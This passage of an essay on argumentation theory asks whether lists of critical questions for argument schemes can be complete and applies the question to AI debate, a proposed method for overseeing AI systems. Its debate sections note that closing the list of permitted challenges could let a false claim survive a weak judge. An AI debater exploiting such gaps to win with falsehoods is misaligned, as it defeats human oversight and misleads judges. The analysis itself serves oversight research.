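# Incomplete lists of critical questions and closed lists of permitted challenges in AI debate

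## Argument schemes, critical questions and AI debate

Argumentation theory is the study of how people support claims with reasons and how others test those reasons. One of its standard tools is the argument scheme, a pattern that many everyday arguments share, with slots for the particulars. For example, "the doctor says the rash is harmless, so it is harmless" and "the engineer says the bridge will hold, so it will hold" follow the same scheme. Theorists attach to many schemes a short list of critical questions, each of which tests a typical weak point in arguments of that type, such as whether the engineer knows about bridges or whether other engineers agree. Whether such a list can ever be complete is a question for argumentation theory, but it also has a practical side in AI debate, a proposed way of overseeing AI systems in which two of them argue before a weaker judge. Whoever designs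 the debate has to decide which challenges a debater may raise.

### Arguments that hold for now

Anyone who accepts the premises of a deductively valid argument must accept its conclusion or contradict themselves. Most everyday arguments give weaker support. *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008), the standard reference work on the subject, begins with two hikers in Banff, one of whom points at some tracks and says that a bear must have passed. Someone could have faked the tracks, but it is reasonable to believe that a bear passed until somebody finds evidence of fakery. The hiker's argument is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion for now but can fail when new information arrives. It also fits a scheme called argument from sign, which has the premises "A is true here" and "where A is true, B generally is too", and the conclusion "B is true here".

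Logic textbooks long treated many such patterns as fallacies, and appeals to authority were a standard example. Douglas Walton and colleagues think this was a mistake, since courts rely heavily on ballistics and DNA experts and people could not manage ordinary life without expert advice. Critical questions are meant to distinguish good instances of a pattern from bad ones. The method goes back to Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis, which paired schemes with questions. Other researchers ignored it for years before Walton and others took it up.

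### Argument from expert opinion

One of the most discussed schemes has two premises and a conclusion:

- Major premise: E is an expert in a subject domain S, and the proposition A belongs to S.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) applies the scheme to a real dispute. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum paid seven million dollars for a kouros, a Greek statue of a standing nude youth, and experts have since raised many doubts about its age. Stanley Margolis, a professor of geology, found that magnesium had leached out of the statue's dolomite surface. He argued that this takes many centuries, so no forger could have made the statue. The appeal to his testimony fits the scheme, with Margolis as E, geology as S and "no modern forger made this statue" as A.

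Walton, Reed and Macagno attach six critical questions to the scheme. *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) explains what each question tests. The table also shows how each would apply to the statue.

| Name | Critical question | Target | Applied to the statue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | The link from premises to conclusion | How much weight does Margolis's judgement deserve among geologists? |
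| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | The major premise | Is it for a geologist to say what forgers can do? |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | The minor premise | He spoke about the stone's surface. Does A follow? |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | The link from premises to conclusion | Is he honest and careful? |
| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | The link, and also the conclusion | Do other specialists agree? |
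| Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | The link from premises to conclusion | Did he test the stone or just give an opinion? |

The field and opinion questions test the argument's premises. If the claim about forgers lies outside geology, the major premise is false and the argument gives no support to its conclusion.

The expertise, trustworthiness and backup evidence questions don't dispute either premise. A geologist can have said exactly what is attributed to him and still be unreliable, for example because he is biased or never looked at the stone. Such information is an undercutter, meaning that it removes the premises' support for the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. The term comes from the philosopher John Pollock, whose example Walton retells. Someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red, then learns that a red light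 is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

A rebutter is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. Of the six questions, only the consistency question can produce one. If other experts contradict Margolis, their disagreement casts doubt on his reliability and also directly supports the opposite conclusion.

The argument that the statue is ancient faced attacks of both sorts. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same change in the mineral in a laboratory. Her result is much like the red light, because the statue may still be ancient, but its leached surface no longer rules out forgery. The statue's ownership papers also included a letter dated 1952 with a postcode that did not exist until 1972, which is an indirect reason to think the statue is a fake.

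Kastner's result falls under the consistency question. The postcode is harder to place, because it is not an expert's opinion and has no bearing on what Margolis said, how good a geologist he is or what he based his view on. Walton's earlier list, from 1989, covered it, since one of its questions was whether the expert's opinion agrees with the available objective evidence. But that list had no separate question about the expert's personal reliability. Walton describes the six questions as the ones best suited to guide students, not as a complete list, and places further questions beneath them. Under expertise, for example, a critic can ask whether the expert is biased.

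### Who has to bring the evidence

Burden of proof here means the duty to supply reasons at a given stage of a dialogue or lose the point. In Walton and colleagues' account, it shifts back and forth between proponent and critic. If the proponent's argument fits a scheme and the critic accepts its premises, the critic must either provisionally accept the conclusion or ask a critical question. Asking one shifts the burden to the proponent, and the argument defaults unless she answers adequately. An adequate answer restores the argument's original weight. Whether a defeasible argument stands therefore depends a good deal on which questions the critic thinks to ask.

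The account seems to give critics too much power. If asking a question is enough, a critic can stall any argument by asking whether the expert is honest, and then whether she is really honest. The philosopher Robert Pinto objected that a critical question often has no such force and only points the critic to places where counter-evidence might lie. Godden and Walton partly agree. Suppose a proponent argues that someone must do B because B is the way to reach her goal, and a critic asks whether there are other ways. The proponent can fairly answer "None that I can think of," and the critic must then name an alternative if he wants to press on. Other questions challenge an unstated assumption of the argument, and asking them is enough to oblige the proponent to respond.

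Walton shows how this works in Carneades, a program for modelling arguments. For expert opinion, Carneades treats "the assertion rests on evidence" as an assumption, so if the critic asks for the evidence, the proponent must produce some or lose the argument. It treats personal unreliability and conflict with other experts as exceptions, which have no effect until the critic supports them with evidence. In one of Walton's invented cases, the charge that an expert is untrustworthy defeats his testimony because the critic adds that he has lied in the past. Anyone who writes a list of critical questions therefore also has to decide, for each question, which side must provide evidence.

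Formal work such as *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) treats a scheme as a defeasible rule of inference and a critical question as a pointer to a counter-argument. The counter-argument may itself fit a scheme. For example, Kastner's challenge to Margolis rests on her own expertise, so a critic can put the same six questions to it.

### The size and shape of the 2008 compendium

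Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, counts 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes in Walton, Reed and Macagno's compendium, 104 in total. The book's introduction gives the number as 65, but the total depends on how one counts variants. Some schemes have as many as seven critical questions, and 49 of the 104 have none.

Lumer also sorted the questions by what they attack. His counts add up to 168 entries, including a few he found too unclear to classify. Of the 168, 81 concern the truth or justification of a premise, 64 are undercutters and 3 are rebutters. The shortage of rebutters makes some sense, because the typical weaknesses of expert testimony concern the experts, whereas a reason to think an expert's claim is false can come from anywhere. But a critic who sticks to the printed questions will seldom be prompted to argue for the opposite conclusion.

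The catalogue of schemes is also incomplete. Groarke (2009), in a review also titled *Argumentation Schemes*, calls it large but not comprehensive, and points out that one can turn any generalizable form of argument into a scheme. His example is the argument that we should excuse someone because to err is human. No one had catalogued it, he says, though it would be easy to name it "argument from fallibility" and write questions for it. Until someone does, arguments of that type have no list of critical questions.

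### The debate game

AI debate originated with Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI. They started from a problem of supervision. People can train an AI system by judging its answers, but some answers will have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system might notice them and point them out. Its criticism might be flawed too, in which case the first system can say so, and the exchange continues until a person can decide. The simplest version of the game goes like this:

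1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate AI debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge hears a single line of argument rather than everything there is to say about Alaska and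 Bali, and trusts it because each side had a strong incentive to find the other's weakest point.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. In their small experiment, debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. This is thin evidence about arguments in words, because the debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed.

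They also give a theoretical argument, which they present as an analogy. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 when it sides with Alice. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has some statement x that survives every reply y Bob could make. Each further statement adds another quantifier, alternating between "there is" and "for every". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists believe it to be far larger than what H could handle alone.

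The words "every reply" are important. Alice's statement is credible because Bob was free to say anything against it and still could not refute it. He has that freedom in the 2018 game, where a statement can be any sentence of moderate length, but some later protocols are stricter.

Critical questions suggest one way of being stricter. The proponent would name the scheme her argument follows, and that scheme's critical questions would form a closed list, the only challenges the critic could raise. This is attractive because a weak judge would have fewer kinds of move to assess. Alice's objection about the passport would probably still be allowed, because Walton, Reed and Macagno have a scheme for advising someone on how to reach a goal, and one of its questions is whether the person can carry out the recommended action. The objection about the postcode would not be allowed, at least as a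 challenge to Margolis's testimony.

Perhaps the list only needs a seventh question. So the first question is whether any list of critical questions can cover every possible flaw, and theorists disagree even about what "complete" should mean. The second is what follows if a debate permits only the listed challenges. Bob can then raise only those, and they are all a false claim has to survive. It is no longer clear that lying would still be harder than refuting a lie.

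## What it would mean for a list of critical questions to be complete

In a 1996 book, Walton gave a set of critical questions for each argumentation scheme without explaining why he chose them. In a 1998 conference paper, *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, the philosopher J. Anthony Blair asked which questions are the right ones for a given scheme, how many there should be, and how anyone could tell that a list was complete.

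"Complete" can mean several things, and one of Blair's own examples helps to separate them. A man complains about his aching knee, and June tells him to take ibuprofen because his doctor prescribed it for his arthritis. Someone who calls a list of critical questions complete might mean any of these:

- The list covers every flaw in June's particular argument.
- Every argument, including June's, falls under some scheme that has a list.
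- The list covers every kind of flaw that an argument like June's can have.
- If June answers all the questions well, the patient should accept her conclusion.
- Once the patient has asked all the questions, he has to stop.

### The flaws of a single argument

Blair uses the example to show how strong a defeasible argument can be. Suppose the doctor is an expert on arthritis in damaged knees and has looked inside the knee with an arthroscope. Suppose also that nobody has a reason to distrust him, his advice agrees with standard medical judgement, and the patient has no condition that rules out ibuprofen. Blair thinks doubting the advice would then be as irrational as doubting a conclusion with strong inductive support.

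The six questions for expert opinion cover most of this. They prompt the patient to ask about the doctor's expertise, honesty and evidence, and about the views of other doctors, but not about himself. Suppose he has developed a stomach ulcer since the appointment. The doctor is still competent and honest, and other doctors still recommend ibuprofen for knees like his, but he shouldn't take it. One could stretch the consistency question, "Do other experts agree?", to cover this, because a doctor who knew about the ulcer would disagree with the prescription. But a patient who doesn't know that ulcers matter is unlikely to think of his when he reads that question.

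If the ulcer is the only flaw in June's argument, a seventh question about conditions that rule out the drug would complete the list for that argument. The same question would be useless against the geologist's argument about the Greek statue. Completing a list this way is also somewhat circular, because whoever writes the question must already know about the flaw that a critic would use the list to find.

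### Whether every argument has a scheme

June's argument is also advice about how to reach a goal. Godden and Walton discuss a scheme for such advice, called practical reasoning, and one of its critical questions is whether the action has negative side effects. A patient who classified June's argument as practical reasoning would probably have thought of his ulcer sooner. So the flaws a critic's list covers depend partly on which scheme the critic thinks the argument follows.

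The appropriate critical questions also depend on how general the scheme is. Blair points out that June's argument fits both a narrow scheme about doctors, patients and treatments and a broad one about authorities and problems. A question about ulcers and other contraindications would make sense only under the narrow scheme. He asks which level of generality is correct but leaves the answer to others.

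One way to make sure that every argument has a scheme is to use a few very broad ones. The pragma-dialectical school, whose best-known members are Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, recognises only three: arguments from a symptom or sign, arguments from comparison and causal arguments. Almost every argument fits one of these. But June's argument and the hiker's argument about bear tracks would presumably both count as arguments from a sign, and a list of questions that suits both can't include much that is specific to doctors.

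Hans Hansen considers the danger of having too many schemes in *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010). Walton's various presentations offer 15, 25 or 60 schemes. Some arguments won't fit any scheme if there are too few, but having too many makes critics more likely to put an argument under the wrong scheme and so ask the wrong questions. Hansen thinks the right number can be learned only from experience.

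Godden and Walton agree that, in pure theory, a small set of schemes that covers everything without overlaps would be desirable. But they follow Blair, who holds that a classification can only be good or bad for a purpose, so there is no single correct one. They also cite Walton and Chris Reed's more modest standard that the schemes should cover "a significant portion" of everyday argument types, which leaves some arguments without a scheme.

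### Every kind of flaw

To answer Blair's demand, Godden and Walton start from a general theory of good arguments. In this theory, an argument is cogent if and only if its premises are rationally acceptable, are relevant to the conclusion and give sufficient reason to accept it. Some theorists add a fourth criterion, that there are no known better reasons for the opposite conclusion, but Godden and Walton treat this as part of sufficiency. A critical question is legitimate if it tests an argument against one of these criteria. It belongs to a particular scheme if it tests for a typical way that arguments of that type fail.

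This makes it easy to cover every kind of flaw with three questions that apply to any argument: are the premises acceptable, relevant, and sufficient? Yu and Zenker later tried to build a complete list from general questions. Godden and Walton consider the objection that, if the three criteria already settle whether an argument is good, nobody needs critical questions. They reply that critical questions are still useful because they remind people where arguments of a given type usually go wrong. For example, "Is the doctor's advice a sufficient reason?" covers the patient's ulcer but gives the patient no hint of what to check.

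Their reply to Blair is therefore more definite about the kind of questions than about the number. The right questions apply one of the three criteria to one type of argument, and there should be as many as there are typical failures. They don't say how common a failure must be to count as typical. In an earlier version of the work, *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* (2005), Walton and Godden conceded that they had not fully answered Blair's concerns about where the questions come from. In the 2007 paper they claim only to help supply an answer.

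Blair had by then given his own answer. In *A Theory of Normative Reasoning Schemes* (1999), he says that people should choose critical questions that are useful for the purpose at hand. Reasonable people can then disagree about a list, and one scheme can have different lists for different purposes. This is a sensible way to write a checklist for students or doctors, but it gives up on a single correct number of questions, which is what Blair had asked Walton for.

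A middle course between three general questions and an open-ended list of specific ones is to check that each list has at least one question of every important kind. Hansen did this for two of Walton's books, from 1996 and 2006. He sorted the questions by whether they concern the premises, the sufficiency of the premises, possible defeaters, or the nature of the conclusion, and grouped the rest separately. For example, argument from analogy is the inference that what is true of one case is true of a similar case. Two of its questions test the premises, and a third asks whether differences between the cases weaken the comparison. The fourth, about defeaters, asks whether there is another similar case where the conclusion turned out false.

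Hansen found questions about premises under every scheme in both books and questions about sufficiency under about a third of the schemes. Some schemes in the 1996 book had no question about defeaters, and the 2006 book had very few such questions. He considers this a serious gap, because an argument that new information can defeat should come with a question about such information. Adding one to each scheme would easily fill the gap.

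Other theorists would draw the categories differently. Walton and Godden report that Bart Verheij gives critical questions four roles in legal argument: to criticise a scheme's premises, to point to exceptional situations in which nobody should use the scheme, to set conditions for using it, and to point to other arguments that bear on the conclusion. But he sees no need for questions that only ask whether a premise is true. Leaving them out does no harm if critics may deny a premise anyway, so whether a list is complete depends partly on which challenges critics may make without it.

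### Whether good answers are enough

The 1998 paper seems to imply that if June answers every question well, the patient should accept that he ought to take ibuprofen. Blair writes that if the answers show that none of the rebutting conditions apply, "there is simply no reason whatever to deny the conclusion".

Pragma-dialecticians take a similar position. In *Preciseness is a virtue*, Hoppmann (2013) collects their statements, including Bart Garssen's view that someone has applied a scheme correctly if they can satisfactorily answer all the relevant questions their opponent could ask. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst add that the two sides may agree in advance which questions the arguer has to answer. For instance, they might agree that a comparison will be decisive only if nobody can show a relevant difference between the cases. Such a list is complete because both sides have accepted it, but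 it can still miss a flaw that neither of them thought of.

This school also distinguishes critical questions from counter-arguments, which give separate reasons for an incompatible claim. So June could have applied her scheme correctly even if the patient had a good argument for the opposite conclusion.

Godden and Walton describe the critical questions as conditions that are individually necessary but not jointly sufficient. Each is necessary in the sense that the proponent must be able to answer it if someone asks, so a single bad answer can defeat June's argument. Good answers to all of them still can't guarantee her conclusion, because the questions capture only typical failures and her argument might fail in an unusual way.

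The disagreement with Blair is smaller than it looks. His claim is about rebutting conditions, and it extends to the questions only if they cover all those conditions. A year later Blair himself wrote that "we can't make perfect lists of critical questions". He gave several reasons, using arguments that rely on what some source has said:

- Situations differ in unpredictable ways, and some factors matter only in some of them. Disagreement among physicians casts doubt on a diagnosis, but disagreement among film critics hardly matters to someone who has found one critic whose taste always matches their own.
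- Conditions can hold to a degree. Most of the prominent experts may agree while a few don't.
- The confidence a person needs varies. A life-or-death decision calls for near certainty, but a minor convenience doesn't.
- The relevant factors can conflict. In an emergency ward a doctor may need certainty and have only a few minutes.

Only the unpredictability of situations is mainly a problem of missing questions. In the other cases, the critic may ask the right question, get a true answer, and still have to judge whether that answer is good enough. Adding questions won't remove the need for that judgement, so a list could cover every flaw and still not settle whether to accept the conclusion.

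In an example of Pinto's that Hansen retells, an argument from sign may satisfy a customer that a ring is gold, but a court hearing an insurance claim about the same ring would want an expert's opinion. Pinto concludes that fitting a scheme doesn't by itself give an argument any force, because each use of the scheme needs its own justification. Hansen sees some merit in the reply that a shop and a court are different types of dialogue with different standards, but this reply would require an index of which arguments have force in which dialogues. It also wouldn't explain why some arguments from sign are stronger than some arguments from expert opinion.

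Godden and Walton also defend the schemes against Pinto's argument that some arguments fit a scheme yet support nothing from the start, for instance because a premise is unacceptable. They answer that deductively valid arguments can have false premises too, so Pinto would also have to deny that validity is a standard for arguments. Pinto seems willing to do so. The case of the ring matters more to the question of completeness, though. June's answers might be enough for a friend choosing a painkiller but not for a medical tribunal, even if both asked the same questions and got the same answers.

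### When the questioning must stop

Godden and Walton discuss two versions of the completeness problem. One is whether anyone can ever evaluate a defeasible argument thoroughly enough to accept its conclusion. They answer that the evaluation can be complete only relative to a specified body of information, because new information can always defeat the argument. The patient and June can settle whether today's medical records contain a reason against ibuprofen, but tomorrow's test results may reopen the matter. Until they do, the argument can still justify accepting its conclusion provisionally.

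They also quote Walton's view that people should keep such an argument open to questioning until the dialogue closes, and only then weigh all the evidence on both sides. This is reasonable for a trial, which has a procedure for ending, but less helpful to two people who have to decide for themselves whether they have talked for long enough.

The other version is procedural and concerns whether the critic must at some point stop asking and concede. If the proponent can't answer a question satisfactorily, the argument has failed and there is nothing more to ask. The case is harder when she has answered. The patient asks whether the doctor examined the knee, and June says he did. The patient then asks whether the doctor examined it carefully, and she says yes. The patient could go on like this indefinitely.

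Godden and Walton use the burden of proof to stop endless questioning without a closed list. June has to answer the patient's question, but she doesn't have to prove that her answer is satisfactory. If he thinks it isn't, he has to show why, so he must eventually bring new evidence or drop the point. In general, questioning on a point stops when one side can't meet its burden there. But the critic may run out of evidence while the argument still has a flaw. For example, a patient who doesn't know that ibuprofen is bad for ulcers will run out early.

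A critic may also stop long before the end of the list. Godden and Walton mention that he might leave some questions for later, or prefer to give a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion. His silence also doesn't always commit him to anything. In law, for example, a jury may draw its own conclusions from the facts in evidence, even if nobody challenged a lawyer's argument from those facts.

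### Questions that need evidence

This solution depends on who bears the burden of proof at each question, and theorists disagree about that. Pragma-dialecticians hold that asking a critical question carries no burden of proof. Hoppmann reports that van Eemeren and Grootendorst even think a proponent breaks the rules of discussion if she refuses to answer a critical question or prevents her opponent from raising one. Hoppmann himself says only that a question always carries a lighter burden than an objection.

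Pinto (2003), in *Commentary on Reed & Walton*, took almost the opposite view. In passages that Godden and Walton quote, he treats the questions as pointers to counter-evidence. He also places them in the critic's own reasoning, outside the dialogue, so merely asking one obliges nobody to do anything. If Pinto is right, a missing question makes a flaw harder to find, but a critic who finds the flaw some other way has lost nothing.

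Godden and Walton reply that this is true of only some questions. They use the same distinction as Carneades, citing work by Walton, Reed and Henry Prakken. Someone who asks an assumption question challenges something the argument takes for granted, while someone who asks an exception question alleges that something unusual is wrong with this case. So the patient may ask what evidence the doctor had without giving a reason for doubt, but he has to support a suggestion that the doctor is dishonest.

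The distinction works well for expert opinion but less well for practical reasoning. Godden and Walton point out that every critical question for practical reasoning matches a premise that the scheme states openly. By the test above, none of these questions should require evidence from the critic. Yet a patient who asks the earlier question about other ways to reach a goal has to name an alternative to ibuprofen if June knows of none.

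Godden and Walton conclude that a critic can ask the same question in two ways. In the weak sense, he is only probing, and June must answer, but a brief answer is enough. The question can still defeat her argument if it makes her realise that she never considered physiotherapy. In the strong sense, the question is an objection. It implies that a better alternative exists, and the patient has to support that claim like any other. So the wording of a question on a list doesn't always determine who has to provide evidence.

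I think this answers Pinto's claim that asking never has any force, because a proponent who can't defend an assumption has a problem whether or not the critic has evidence.

Much of his view still holds for exception questions. The list for expert opinion includes the trustworthiness question, so in one sense it covers the possibility that a drug company pays the doctor to prescribe its products. But a patient who can't find out about the payments can't make the objection succeed, however complete the list is.

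## Arguments that no list of critical questions can be exhaustive

Godden and Walton concede that critical questions capture only the typical failures of an argument. There are four arguments that no one, however patient, could complete the list by adding questions about the untypical failures. They come from artificial intelligence, logic and argumentation theory, and some are much better than others.

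### Exceptions without end

Suppose someone argues that a family can cross a river because there is a rowboat on the bank. A critic can ask whether the boat has oars, whether the oars are broken, whether the rowlocks are there and whether the oars fit them. The computer scientist John McCarthy uses this example in *Circumscription* (1980) to introduce what he calls the qualification problem. He wanted to write a program with common sense that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce what to do. But a full statement of when a boat will get people across seemed to need an impractical number of qualifications, and even then "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

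Applied to critical questions, the argument goes like this:

1. A defeasible argument relies on a rule that has exceptions.
2. However many exceptions someone has listed, there is always another one.
3. A critical question about a specific exception covers that exception and no others.
4. So no finite list of such questions covers every exception.

McCarthy offers a story, not a proof, to support the claim that there is always another exception. In one well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving this puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. The puzzle doesn't exclude a bridge, though it never mentions one. Once bridges are ruled out, the man proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having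 some of the party hang on to the outside of the boat. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, then worries about a sea monster.

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle can be reduced to three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, with the task of finding a sequence of permitted moves from 331 to 000. Sea monsters can't come up in that version, and a short list of checks would cover every possible mistake. McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to build this reduction into the problem, since people understand the puzzle without it. Still, it shows that the argument against exhaustive lists, which holds for real rivers and boats because their exceptions are endless, can fail in a game whose designer has fixed every object and every move.

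Ignoring improbable exceptions would also shorten the list, but a list of only the probable ones, however useful, wouldn't be exhaustive. McCarthy objects to relying on probability because people usually settle on the normal case before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, so they have no probabilities to compare. Someone who writes critical questions has the same difficulty, because nobody can judge an exception improbable before thinking of it.

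The best objection is that a critic can ask the single question "Would anything prevent it?", which covers oars, leaks and sea monsters without naming any of them. McCarthy's own solution to the qualification problem is similar. He writes the rule as "a boat can take people across a river unless something prevents it", then adds circumscription, a formal rule for conjecturing that the known obstacles are the only ones.

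It works as follows. Let P(x) mean "x prevents the crossing", and let A(P) be everything the reasoner knows about such obstacles. Let Φ be any other description, and let A(Φ) be the same facts with Φ written in place of P. Circumscription then lets the reasoner assume that

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if the facts would still be true with Φ in place of P, and everything that fits Φ is an obstacle, then the only obstacles are those that fit Φ. If the reasoner knows of one obstacle, a leak, then Φ(x) can mean "x is the leak". The known facts remain true with Φ in place of P, so the reasoner concludes that the leak is the only obstacle. If someone then reports that the oars are missing, the substitution no longer keeps all the facts true, and the conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises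 are added. Circumscription drops this property so that new information can defeat a conclusion.

McCarthy also shows how a general clause and a list can be combined. In his example of a world of toy blocks, moving one block onto another succeeds unless something prevents it. He then lists some possible obstacles, such as one of the objects not being a block or already having something on top of it. This is much like a general critical question with specific ones under it, and anyone can add to the list without rewriting the rule.

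So a list that ends with a catch-all question can cover every exception, but that question is hard to answer. As McCarthy says, the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. A proponent who hasn't looked under the boat can honestly reply that she knows of nothing that would prevent the crossing. McCarthy also admits that, read literally, a rule of this kind seems to mean only that a tool will do its job unless it won't. The rule is still useful because it suggests making a plan to use the tool. Similarly, the catch-all question is a reminder that something may be wrong, but it gives a critic no guidance on where to look. For this reason McCarthy treats circumscription as a rule of inference in puzzles but only as a rule of conjecture in life.

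This is the strongest of the four arguments. It rules out an exhaustive list of specific questions for everyday arguments, but not a list with a catch-all question, if "exhaustive" means only that every flaw falls under some question.

### Lists collected from examples

A doctoral student once asked Walton how he had constructed his schemes. Walton answered that he had studied many examples of arguments, especially ones associated with fallacies, and looked for common patterns. The philosopher Ian Dove quotes this answer in a commentary on Lumer's *Argument schemes* (2011) and remarks that the results of this method depend on which examples one happens to study.

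This suggests another argument against exhaustive lists. The first premise is that people who compile lists learn about a flaw by seeing arguments that have it, so they will probably omit any flaw missing from their examples. The second is that the method gives them no way to tell when they have seen every flaw. So nobody has good reason to believe that a list compiled this way is complete. This conclusion is weaker than McCarthy's, since a list might include every flaw by luck, but there is more evidence for it.

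Much of that evidence comes from Lumer's 2022 study of Walton, Reed and Macagno's compendium. Each scheme has between zero and seven critical questions, and Lumer finds no kind of question that accompanies every scheme. Some schemes have several questions of one kind and none of any other.

The most surprising gap concerns missing premises. "She is an expert and she says so, therefore it is true" needs a further premise, such as "what experts say about their field is usually true". Most schemes in the compendium leave out a linking premise like this. Walton and colleagues omit it deliberately, partly because everyday speakers do and partly because it is risky to attribute a premise to someone who can deny having meant it. Lumer thinks the critical questions should then at least ask for the missing premise. He finds only one in the compendium that does, which asks why an arguer's pragmatic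 inconsistency (roughly, failing to practise what they preach) is a relevant reason for not accepting their argument.

Another gap is in the scheme called argument from position to know. Suppose a visitor asks a passer-by the way to the town hall, hears that it is on the left and concludes that it is on the left. The scheme has three critical questions:

- Is the source in a position to know?
- Is the source honest?
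- Did the source really say this?

The visitor could ask all three questions without finding out that a second passer-by would say the town hall is on the right. The list for expert opinion includes the consistency question to catch such disagreements, and Lumer is astonished that the list for position to know has no equivalent. Walton and colleagues could easily add one, but Lumer points out that the visitor still wouldn't learn from it what to do once the two sources disagree.

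The gap is awkward because Walton had used conflicting sources to argue against a rival account. The philosopher Wesley Salmon treated testimony of this kind as a probabilistic argument. Walton objected that two sources could then make incompatible claims probable at the same time. If one passer-by's word makes "left" 95 percent likely and the other's makes "not left" 95 percent likely, the two probabilities add up to more than one. Lumer replies that a probabilistic argument has to use the best information available, so the first calculation is out of date as soon as the second passer-by speaks. His own version includes the premise that the listener has no better information. He thinks Walton's objection counts against Walton's own scheme, which has neither such a premise nor a question that serves the same purpose. Walton could fairly answer that two defeasible arguments can conflict without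 contradiction, but a visitor who relied on the list might never learn of the conflict.

Lumer then tries adding the source's honesty to the scheme as a premise. Every critical question is now simply about a premise, but the argument can still go wrong in ordinary ways. The passer-by may never have checked, may have checked badly, may have forgotten the answer, or may have a special reason to lie on this occasion.

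Lumer's harshest verdict, that 79 of the 104 schemes are invalid, rests on his own criteria. He counts a scheme as valid only if using it correctly guarantees that the conclusion is acceptable, meaning true, probably true or close to the truth. This is not deductive validity, because he accepts probabilistic arguments. He says he relied on the usual requirements that premises be acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and turned to his own theory only where these were not specific enough. But much of his disagreement with Walton is about what counts as sufficient.

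His breakdown of the 79 is more informative than the total:

| Lumer's diagnosis | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Deductively valid, but with a false premise | 4 |
| Invalid, but simple additions would repair it | 18 |
| Invalid, with no easy repair | 57 |

The 18 repairable schemes include position to know and expert opinion. The usual repair adds a statistical premise and the premises that the critical questions ask about, so someone who already regards the questions as part of the scheme will find these 18 less defective than Lumer does. The 57 include nearly all the schemes for analogy and for practical reasoning. Lumer thinks these have the wrong structure, which more questions wouldn't fix. His verdict is therefore mostly about the schemes and bears only indirectly on whether the questions are complete.

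Lumer also guesses that the compendium contains less than one percent of the schemes that someone could write in the same style. He points out that most of its schemes have a single logical form, "if p then q; p; so q", or a defeasible version of it, while deductive logic alone has more than a hundred forms in current use. He compares learning argumentation from such a list to learning a foreign language by memorising whole sentence patterns with a few blanks, instead of words and grammar. Goddu (2021) reports a similar complaint from other theorists, that little or no theory underpins the notion of a scheme.

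Lumer's 2011 paper tries to derive types of argument from deductive logic, probability theory and the theory of practical rationality. Dove objects that deriving the lists of critical questions from a theory doesn't guarantee that they are complete either. At Lumer's most general level, all deductive arguments look the same, with some reasons and a conclusion that follows from them. Anyone who wants more specific help has to separate particular patterns, and each pattern brings its own questions. For an argument with an "if" in it, for example, one question is whether the "if" is about what is the case or what would be the case, because some inferences may be safe with one and not the other. The compiler must again choose which patterns to include, probably by how often people use them, and the list again becomes long and incomplete.

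Dove still thinks a list with a theory behind it is better than one without. His objection also leaves open whether a theory could produce a complete list of general questions, which is roughly what Lumer attempts with his own typology of questions. Lumer (2016), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, acknowledges that specific lists also have advantages. Lay people find schemes close to everyday speech easy to use, and a question about counter-evidence can be much more precise about what to look for when the scheme fixes the argument's subject.

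### Errors that resist classification

In *Formal Logic* (1847), the mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote that there is no classification of the ways in which people may arrive at an error, and doubted that there ever could be. Fallacy theorists often repeat the remark. It threatens lists of critical questions too:

1. An exhaustive list sorts every possible failure of an argument into a fixed number of kinds, one or more for each question.
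2. Nobody can sort failures of reasoning into a fixed number of kinds.
3. So nobody can write an exhaustive list.

De Morgan asserts the claim about sorting but doesn't prove it. In a 1975 essay, the philosopher Gerald Massey gave an argument that seems to support it. He claimed that logicians can prove arguments valid but, with the logical theory they have, can't in general prove arguments invalid.

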